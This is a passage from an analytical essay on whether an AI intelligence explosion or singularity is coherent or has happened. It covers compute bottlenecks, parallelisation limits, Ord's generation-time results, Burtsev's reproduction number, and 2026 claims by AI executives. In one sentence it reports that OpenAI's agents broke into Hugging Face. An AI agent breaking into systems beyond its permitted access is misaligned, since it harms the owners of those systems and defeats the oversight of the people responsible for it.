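Chan and colleagues say that such equations break down in this limit. Researchers have to solve some problems one after another, and chips can do only a limited number of operations per second. As software approaches computational and physical limits, r must eventually fall below 1. Economists have also tested these equations mostly on growth of a few percent per year, so we have little evidence that they hold when software improves a millionfold in a year and a half.

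The equation also ignores training time. The longest training runs now last three months or more, so a company that relies on them can't make its AI twice as good in 17 seconds. Short additional training of an existing model or more efficient training would reduce the delay, but nobody knows how much either would help. The first few rows of the table are a possible but uncertain forecast. The last row shows only what the equation gives far outside the conditions it was made for.

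### Can researchers replace experiments?

Researchers test most new ideas by training models, which uses compute. A million AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have more time to plan each experiment but no more chips to run it on. If careful planning can replace experiments, economists would call labour and compute substitutes. If it can't, they are complements, like taxi drivers and taxis, and hiring more drivers soon becomes useless without more taxis.

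Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for compute in research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this period, and they look at how research compute per employee changed in response. If firms use σ% more compute per employee when the price of labour rises by 1% relative to compute, σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

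They ran the analysis in two ways. The first measures research compute in operations and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour replaces compute easily. The second measures compute by how many experiments a firm could run at the size of its largest models, on the assumption that bigger models need bigger tests. It gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

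These two results imply opposite conclusions about a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion occurs under the familiar condition, r > 1. If σ is below 1, software quality can grow explosively only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, partly because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

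The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. Their only figure for research compute was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm and year. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is one of the quantities the analysis is supposed to examine. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate of research compute could be badly wrong.

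Better software might also ease the bottleneck by reducing the computing each experiment needs, so that the same chips could run more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, there is no such benefit, because a better algorithm that makes small experiments more informative also makes the largest models more capable, and an experiment at the new frontier uses as large a share of the chips as before.

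How far software can improve on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Developers already use small training runs to forecast the results of larger ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller at small scale. A lab that tested ideas only on tiny models could miss a similar invention, or even reject it because it did worse at that size.

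Even a mild hardware bottleneck limits how fast software can improve, however many AI researchers are added. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83, a little below 1. With this formula, if a company put an unlimited number of superintelligent AIs to work on its existing chips, software progress would speed up by a factor of at most about 30. That would still mean a year of progress every 12 days.

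Hardware growth could remove the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues studied a system in which AI automates both software and hardware research. They found that an explosion is possible in principle even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as automation advances quickly enough in both areas. But AI would then be improving with the help of better chips, so it would still need them for further progress.

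### Can a million researchers work at once?

The economist Phil Trammell (2026) raises a different objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. It would apply even if experiments needed no extra compute. Trammell points out that two factories can make twice as many chairs as one by doing the same thing, but two research teams that invent the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

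Under the standard equation, enough researchers could make progress at any speed, even with λ set below 1 to account for some duplicated work. Trammell considers this implausible. To double a robot factory's productivity, engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Without better tools, no number of engineers could do this in ten minutes.

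A computer can't try every possible model at once. If a model had ten trillion weights and each could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. A device that could store them all, built with present technology, would be so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Trammell adds "parallelisation technology" to the equation, meaning anything that helps researchers work at the same time, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If the technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual prediction holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may also be slower, and if it improves more slowly still, AI research could settle at a higher growth rate without continuing to accelerate.

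Nobody has measured which of these would happen. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their records immediately. But identical researchers tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

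### How much room is left?

Even a fast feedback loop could end early if software were already close to the best possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that present software is far from that point. The paper uses an estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations, and compares this with GPT-6, then still hypothetical, trained with 10²⁹. If that model were as capable as a person, it would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently.

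They expect the limit to be well beyond the efficiency of a human brain. An artificial network can use the same weights in many places at once, which a brain can't do. The rules that developers use to balance network size against training data also suggest that a brain would learn best from about 10,000 times more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would accelerate. They expect training to become about 1,000 times more efficient over a decade if it doesn't, and a billion times more efficient if it does. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also gives a wide range for how much software could improve in total after AI can fully automate AI research, from a million to ten quadrillion times (10⁶ to 10¹⁶).

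The comparison with human learning is a weak basis for such precise figures. The number of operations in a brain is a rough estimate, because nobody knows how much of what a neuron does matters for thinking. The figure of 10²⁴ operations also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby starts with. If much of our ability to learn quickly is inherited, developers might need a great deal of compute to find an equivalent.

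Even if a better method exists, it may also be impossible to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that the feedback loop could meet diminishing returns long before it reached the limit. Their figures for past progress also come from the period when compute was growing rapidly, so those figures have the problem that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

These estimates do show how unrealistic the equation becomes near its singularity. On the schedule in the table, software would become a million times better in less than 19 months, and the remaining factor of ten billion in Forethought's range would take less than three more days.

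### What better software does for a chip

A software intelligence explosion would greatly increase what each chip can do. In Whitfill and Wu's version of the equation, the amount of research labour is

L = H + A × K ÷ c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute available for running AI, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher with the original software. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and can run 1,000 AI researchers. After nine doublings of A, it can run 512,000 on the same chips. If half the chips then fail, it can run 256,000. If all of them fail, K is zero, and so is A × K ÷ c, however large A has become. Only the human researchers are left.

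The company could also use its better software to save hardware. After nine doublings, it would need about two chips to run the original 1,000 AI researchers.

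## Is the singularity a well-defined threshold?

If software became infinitely good in under 19 months, that would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Most people who write about the technological singularity mean something else, and their definitions differ. But anyone who claims that AI has evolved beyond its hardware *since* the singularity assumes that the singularity has at least a rough date.

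### Five definitions

The oldest of the well-known definitions comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of his friend. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and ways of life were changing faster and faster. History seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines. Just before this, he reports von Neumann's fear that people might one day lose interest in science, so the conversation may have been about culture as much as technology.

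In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He didn't call this explosion a singularity, but many later authors do.

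The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the singularity with superhuman intelligence, which he considered its essence. He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This intelligence could come from AI, a large computer network, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

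Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He dates it to 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence built that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is a system at the human level, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argues that each level would lead to the next unless something prevented it. The argument requires only that some abilities go with intelligence and that each system can increase those abilities in its successor, so he doesn't need to define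 intelligence.

| What happens | What changes | Point or period | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human affairs can't continue as before | The pace of technology and ways of life, with no unit of measurement | Unclear | Historians agree, perhaps much later, that an era has ended |
| A machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual task | Ability compared with the best people | A point, followed by an explosion of unknown length | The machine beats the leading experts in every field, including machine design |
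| Superhuman intelligence appears and old models fail | Intelligence, and people's ability to predict | A point, after years of warning signs | Superhuman performance, and forecasts that stop working |
| Technology transforms human life irreversibly | Computation per dollar, and the power of machine intelligence | A period | Computer prices, and changes in how people live |
| AI leads to AI+ and then to AI++ | Any abilities that each system can increase in the next | A series of points | Tests against the most capable people, and later tests that no person can pass |

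Computation per dollar is the easiest of these quantities to measure but the least informative. Someone could confirm a billionfold increase from price lists without learning whether human life had changed irreversibly.

Vinge listed some warning signs, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs. He also thought that ideas were spreading faster, since they seemed to enter the culture in about 18 months rather than decades, although he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Even with such signs, he expected the final step to come as a surprise, perhaps to researchers who thought they were only adjusting some settings.

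### Three schools

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing different ideas together. In a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he distinguishes three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim:

- Accelerating change. The core claim is that technology helps to produce more technology, so progress speeds up. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise predictions of when new inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil in this school.
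- The event horizon. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future much stranger than we expect. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do. This is Vinge's school.
- The intelligence explosion. The core claim is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process produces superintelligence. Yudkowsky counts Good and himself as supporters.

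The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, long after the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The second school holds that nobody can make such a prediction. The third holds that the trend would greatly underestimate progress, because the new minds would improve technology at the speed of electronics.

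Yudkowsky's argument is convincing against anyone who holds all three strong claims, but few people have to hold all three, and the core claims alone don't contradict each other. The core claims still don't define a single threshold, because they are about different things. Accelerating change, for example, has no special moment, since on this account progress was already speeding up thousands of years ago. Yudkowsky also mentions an old definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. That would be near the end of the acceleration, long after the first superhuman machine.

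### A shared core

The computer scientist Amnon Eden was more optimistic. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), he argues that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence so far above ours that IQ tests become meaningless, acceleration in some quantity, and a discontinuity that marks a turning point in history.

Even von Neumann's account, the most famous, may not fit. Eden uses his words as the standard statement of discontinuity, but if Vinge is right about them, von Neumann wasn't thinking of superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. On the scale of cosmic history, he sees the arrival of superintelligence as no more important than earlier steps towards complexity. Eden reasonably treats him as a critic of the singularity, but excluding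 him makes it less surprising that the remaining accounts agree.

More seriously, the shared features don't fix a date. Eden notes that some authors expect the turning point to last a few hours and others expect decades. The accelerating quantity may be intelligence, computations per dollar, economic growth or the rate at which energy flows through a given mass of matter, depending on the author.

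Economic growth shows how much the choice of measure matters. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggests that superhuman machines could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. By this measure, growth has already accelerated greatly twice without superintelligence.

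Suppose an AI becomes better than any person at AI research in 2031 and at every other intellectual task in 2034. The economy starts to double every month in 2040, and by 2050 ordinary life has changed beyond recognition. All the careful writers Eden discusses could agree that a singularity took place, because this history includes superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. But they could disagree about when. Good's machine would exist by 2034, so that is one possible date, while an economist might choose 2040 and a historian 2050. If an AI somehow left its hardware in 2036, it would have done so after the singularity by the first date but before it by the other two.

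Someone could settle this by requiring all three features and dating the singularity from the last one to appear, but each feature would still need its own threshold. For superintelligence, one question is which humans the machine has to surpass. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that human intelligence covers a range, and that predictions about passing "the human level" often don't specify whether they mean an average person or the smartest who ever lived.

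### Exponential growth never becomes infinite

People often describe the singularity as the point where a curve of exponential growth shoots upwards. Walsh, a computer scientist, objects that exponential growth has no mathematical singularity. He compares two formulas, in which t is time:

- 1/(1 − t) is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. At t = 1 it has no value, because it would mean dividing by zero.
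- 2^t is just under 2 at all three of those times and exactly 2 at t = 1. It goes on doubling at regular intervals and has a finite value at every later time.

The second curve grows by the same percentage every year, so it has no special moment. Where it seems to bend sharply upwards depends on where the graph ends. If you extend the graph by another ten doublings, the old bend looks flat and a new one appears further along.

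The shape of the curve also depends on how we measure intelligence. If each AI scores ten times higher than the last, the scores are 10, 100 and 1,000, which is exponential growth. If we count the zeros instead, the scores are 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight line. The machines are the same in both cases, and nobody has shown which scale is right.

A change of scale can even create a singularity. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score rises steadily towards 1, which represents perfect play. The program scores t at time t, so it plays perfectly at t = 1. If we instead rate it by the formula 1/(1 − score), its rating goes to infinity at the same moment. But the program has only become perfect at chess, and its original score rose at the same rate throughout.

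Walsh's definition requires a machine that can redesign itself, followed by exponential growth in its intelligence. He doubts that this will happen, partly because being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. Each improvement may also be smaller than the last. A machine that starts with an intelligence of 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on can improve forever without reaching 200. Yet in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, which, without exponential growth, would be a singularity by Vinge's definition but not by his own.

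### Faster thought and outside observers

A computer twice as fast does the same work in half the time, but it doesn't necessarily do better work. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which takes intelligence far beyond the human level. He reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in an *observable* quantity within a finite time, which raises the question of who is observing.

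He imagines a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world. If faster computers speed up the programs and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants don't notice, because their clocks run faster along with their thoughts. They could detect the speed-up only by looking at the outside world, where people would seem to move more and more slowly.

To people outside, the virtual world would run too fast to follow. For a while they could record it and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually, they might not be able to tell what they were recording. Perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it, and an efficient society of programs would have good reason to compress its data. Outsiders might notice heat and a lot of activity without recognising any of it as thought.

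Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion in a virtual society might be unobservable. His extreme cases are a little artificial, since programs that improved medicines or machines for people outside would leave evidence anyone could check. He accepts that insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, at least for a time. Still, the scenario is a problem for definitions that depend on what people experience, because perhaps neither insiders nor outsiders would ever experience an explosion. Unlike supporters of a software intelligence explosion, Hutter also thinks an explosion in the virtual society is implausible without more computing resources, even if its algorithms improved.

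### When does growth become infinite?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "singularity" in the strict mathematical sense. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from the equation

dA/dt = k × A^p,

where A is the AI's capability and k is a constant. He calls the exponent r, but p avoids confusion with the ratio λ/β, which other researchers call r. In the standard model of automated software research, p = 1 + λ − β. If β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1, so the two conditions agree. The numbers usually differ, however. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

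When p is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation, and that faster-than-exponential growth need not end this way. The more general form is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability.

To find out whether A becomes infinite, add up the time for each small gain. At a speed of f(A), a gain of dA takes dA/f(A). The total time from the starting level A₀ to infinity is therefore

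t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral has a finite value, there is a singularity at that time. If the integral is infinite, A may grow enormously, but it never reaches infinity. With a natural logarithm (log), three rules give these times for a system that starts at A = 2:

| Speed of progress | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 | From 1,024 to 2,048 | From 2 to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
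| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Never |
| A × log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.10 | Never |
| A² | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The middle row is Ord's counterexample. Each doubling is faster than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential, but the doubling times don't shrink quickly enough to have a finite total. A takes 0.69 units of time to go from 2 to 4, another 0.69 to reach 16, and another 0.69 to reach 256. Squaring A always takes the same time, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

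Such a rule could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grew in proportion to log A, for example because they had more colleagues to learn from. Ord later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same formula, for the same reason, in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil, the author most closely associated with the technological singularity, didn't expect a mathematical one because he thought it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

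These results also limit what measurements can prove. Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability never becomes infinite, even though the early data look like the start of a singularity. The integral depends on f at every future level, and a few months or years of data cover only a small part of that range. Ord accepts that such data are some evidence, but they can't confirm or rule out a singularity unless we already know what kind of rule progress follows.

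### The time for each generation

The equations so far also leave out the time it takes to design a better AI, train it and use it to develop the next one. Ord calls this the generation time.

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker has a similar delay. The microphone picks up a sound, the loudspeaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks it up again. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes them well enough, but in AI research each step may last for months.

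If every generation of AI takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each makes a finite improvement, however large, so capability can't become infinite by any date. A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. This is possible if the first takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, since the total never exceeds one year. It isn't possible if they take a half, a third, a quarter and so on, because that total grows without limit.

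Ord proves that there is a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over the generations. The size of each improvement matters little. An AI that gains only one point per generation would become infinitely capable in a year if its first generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before. If every generation took a week, an AI would never become infinitely capable, even if it became a million times better each time.

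Only six three-month training runs would fit into the 19 months of the software forecast, so each generation would have to be more than 300 times better than the last to reach the fiftieth doubling. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while, but not infinite.

Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress starts at its human pace, speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, and becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once the generation time reaches its minimum. Later, it slows as AI approaches some limit. Progress never becomes infinite in this account, and the threshold could reasonably be placed at any of at least three points. Ord also warns that the result isn't reassuring about safety, since steady progress at ten times the present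 speed would bring ten years of change every year.

### What this demands of hardware

Ord discusses an early model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which faster hardware leads to the singularity. In the model, AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the speed becomes infinite after a total of four years. By the twentieth doubling, the AIs would have about two minutes to design, manufacture and install chips twice as fast as the last ones.

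Such short generations are probably least likely in chip production, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes as the feedback loop with the longest delays. Ord says that replacing the current technology for printing the finest patterns on chips could take decades. Improving a model's main training takes months, while an AI can rewrite some of the software around itself in seconds. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same.

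The time between software generations can't reach zero on fixed hardware either. Each generation requires at least one physical step, and the Margolus–Levitin limit rules out infinitely many steps in a finite time. Even Lloyd's ultimate laptop could run at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ generations per second. A singularity in the strict sense would therefore require impossible hardware.

The exception is a singularity that comes only from the way we measure. Suppose we rate an AI by the average time between its mistakes. When it stops making mistakes, this rating becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only risen to 100%. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity. Ord gives METR's time horizon as a partly similar case. It measures how long a task can be, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, for an AI to have a 50% chance of completing it. It could in theory become infinite for an AI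 that did one kind of computer work perfectly but still lacked creativity or the ability to learn quickly. Such a change could happen on an ordinary computer, but few people would call it the singularity.

### When improvements start to multiply

A less demanding definition would put the threshold where improvements in AI begin to multiply, whether or not they ever become infinite. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and doctors call this average the reproduction number. For AI research, Burtsev defines it as

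R = χ × a ÷ h.

- a is how strongly a gain in an AI's research ability could increase later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, training and all the other steps before it reaches the next AI.
- h is how quickly further progress gets harder. Burtsev writes it as σ, a letter that economists also use for the elasticity of substitution.

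If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, while below 1 its effects fade. Burtsev calculates the outcome for different strengths of feedback. He places present ability at 0, general human-level AI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the current approach to AI at 1. The second column follows from his formula.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Abilities at which R is above 1 | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
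|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | None | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | About 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0 to about 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0 to about 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The level of ability at which AI crosses the threshold depends on a. With a at 3, AI passes the threshold at 0.11 and drops below it again at 0.30, before reaching the human level. With a at 6 or 15, AI is above the threshold from the start. With a at 0.5, AI never reaches the threshold, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. These results aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit surveys of experts, and nobody has measured the other numbers well enough to know which row is closest to reality.

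The crossing would also be hard to detect. If R rises from 0.98 to 1.02, the effect of an improvement grows by 2% per round instead of shrinking by 2%, and that difference would be lost in the usual noise of AI tests. A company can also speed up research by hiring more people or buying more chips while R stays below 1, so fast progress wouldn't prove that R had passed 1. To find R, someone would have to measure how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

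Even well above the threshold, the delay between generations limits how fast AI can improve. If R is 2 and the delay is half a year, an improvement's effects can at most double every half year, no matter how many researchers a company has.

It may not be possible to name the company that crossed the threshold first. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and each gain 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Together they have an R of 1.2, so improvements multiply across the industry even though neither lab could sustain this alone.

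Burtsev's threshold is more precise than the older ones, and it can exist in a finite world. But the balance it describes can later reverse, so it doesn't divide history into before and after. It also lacks most of what Vinge and Kurzweil had in mind, since R could pass 1 while AI was still well below human level and daily life was hardly changing.

### A horizon that moves

Vinge's definition also includes the idea that people can no longer predict what comes next. Writers often compare this limit to the event horizon of a black hole. Nothing inside the horizon can escape, including light, so people outside can't see what happens there. Eden suggests that we similarly can't foresee what would follow superintelligence.

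A limit on prediction depends on who is predicting, unlike a black hole's horizon, whose position depends on the black hole and not on how clever the observers are. A specialist can often predict further ahead than a novelist, and a superintelligent machine might predict its own future quite well. Such a machine would face no horizon at the moment when people could no longer predict events.

The limit also depends on what someone wants to predict. A weak player can't say which moves a chess computer will make but can safely predict that it will win. After a singularity, people could still predict that the Sun would rise and that machines would need energy. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge, debated on an email list whether people could understand posthumans at all. Vinge's own essay includes several guesses about life after the singularity, so he can't have thought it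 was entirely unpredictable.

The horizon also moves with the observer. If forecasters can see 20 years ahead, their limit in 2000 is 2020, and by 2010 it has moved to 2030, so they never reach it. Faster progress could shorten their view from 20 years to five, and Vinge reports something like this among science fiction writers. They could once set their unknowable futures millions of years away, but by 1993 even stories about travel between planets seemed to lie beyond the limit. Dating the singularity this way would require choosing how short the view must become, and a cutoff of five years would give an earlier date than a cutoff of five days.

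The philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that people might cross the singularity without noticing. The comparison with black holes supports this, since an astronaut who falls through the horizon of a very large black hole feels nothing unusual at that moment. People living through rapid change may likewise adjust week by week and never identify a day on which the future became unpredictable. Unpredictability is also poor evidence of superintelligence, because wars and financial crises make forecasts fail too.

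### Vague or ambiguous?

The word "singularity" is still meaningful, since many useful words have vague boundaries. People can disagree about whether a certain minute of dusk counts as night and still be certain that it is night at midnight and not at noon.

Good's threshold is vague because it has borderline cases. A pocket calculator is clearly not an ultraintelligent machine, although it multiplies better than anyone. A machine that far surpassed the best people in every science, art and profession clearly would be one. Reasonable people could disagree about a machine that did so in 95% of fields but failed at comedy. The claim that we have already crossed the threshold can still be true or false, as long as the machines in question are not borderline cases.

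An ambiguous word has several meanings, each of which may be precise. In the northern hemisphere, weather services start winter on 1 December, while astronomers start it at the solstice about three weeks later. On 10 December, "winter has begun" is true in the first sense and false in the second. The speaker can settle the question by saying which winter they mean, but more careful observation of the weather won't settle it.

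"Singularity" is vague and ambiguous. According to a LessWrong entry, its meanings include a time of rapid change and the creation of a mind greater than a human one. Eden also calls the term ambiguous, although he finds a core common to its uses, because some writers mean superintelligent machines and others mean people whom technology has made superintelligent. Vinge would probably not see these as two meanings, since he treats both as routes to the same event. But the difference matters for a claim about AI and its hardware, because if the first superhuman minds were people with enhanced brains, Vinge's singularity could happen before any AI had surpassed them.

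A precise definition won't remove the ambiguity if people keep using the word in other ways. Ord's singularity is exact, but no physical system can reach it in any sense that matters here. Burtsev's threshold is also exact, but AI could cross it and then cross back. The vaguer idea of a machine that surpasses every person is easier to apply because some cases clearly fit it and others clearly don't.

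The ambiguity can also make a bad argument look good. Someone might show that AI progress has become faster, call this the singularity, and then describe what superhuman machines can do now that it has happened. The evidence shows only that progress has accelerated, but the conclusion depends on the word's other meaning, the arrival of superhuman machines.

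## Has such a threshold been crossed?

Several leaders of AI companies have said that the singularity has begun or already arrived. They rarely define it, so no one can check their claims without first supplying a definition.

### Who says so

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He didn't define either term. He also wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so he wasn't claiming that a superhuman machine existed. His evidence was that AI tools had begun to help researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described technological progress as one smooth exponential curve, which fits badly with an event horizon because such a curve has no special point.

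A year later, Altman went further and claimed that the singularity had arrived. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported this on 27 July, days after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* describes the singularity as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself, but it isn't clear whether this definition is Altman's or the magazine's.

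Elon Musk has made the claim more often. He last made it in a reply on his social network X on 22 November 2026, two days after Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) gives his words as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He didn't name the system he meant or offer evidence in the post.

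Others in the industry are more careful. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity was standing at the "foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity is still ahead. On the day of Musk's post, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of an AI that could improve itself without limit. Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026) points out that Wang was describing an approaching future, while Musk thinks the threshold has already been crossed. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, which implies that he did not think one existed yet.

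### The case for a singularity already under way

The best case that such a threshold has been crossed rests on seeing the singularity as a gradual process. On this view, waiting for a dramatic day is a mistake, because people get used to each advance before the next one comes. Altman gives the example of people who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel.

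Stefan Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) makes this case with more recent evidence. It argues that AI now produces new knowledge, that developers use some of this knowledge to build better AI, and that this loop is what the word "singularity" has always meant. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved an old partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, but said plainly that this wasn't a proof. A full proof was announced three months later.

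Bauschard still called the proof "claimed" on 28 November and says that his argument doesn't need every result to hold. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, treats the proof as settled. He reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Even a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports only the first half of Bauschard's loop, since it doesn't make Claude's successor any better. His best example for the second half is OpenAI's October proof about multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that make up neural networks. The method taught at school takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and OpenAI's proof lowers it to 2.25. Independent mathematicians have written up the argument and extended it.

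With n = 10,000, the school method takes 10¹² multiplications, while 10,000 to the power of 9/4 is only 10⁹. A thousandfold saving on AI chips would make the loop very strong, but the exponent describes only how the work grows as the tables get larger. It leaves out a constant factor that can be enormous. The earlier record methods save work only on tables far too large for any real computer, so AI chips still use something close to the school method. Nothing Bauschard cites shows that the new method would save work on tables that real computers can handle.

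Proponents of a gradual singularity are right that a historic change could happen without a dramatic day, as the Industrial Revolution did. But they still need a way to distinguish a gradual singularity from ordinary progress. Altman's curve would have looked much the same to an engineer in 1970, who could also have said that wonders were becoming routine.

### Replies from the sceptics

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, nobody who says we have reached the Singularity has defined it. That is a good reason not to accept the claim, but the claim might still turn out to be true once someone defines the term. Marcus therefore tries several definitions himself and finds that current AI meets none of them.

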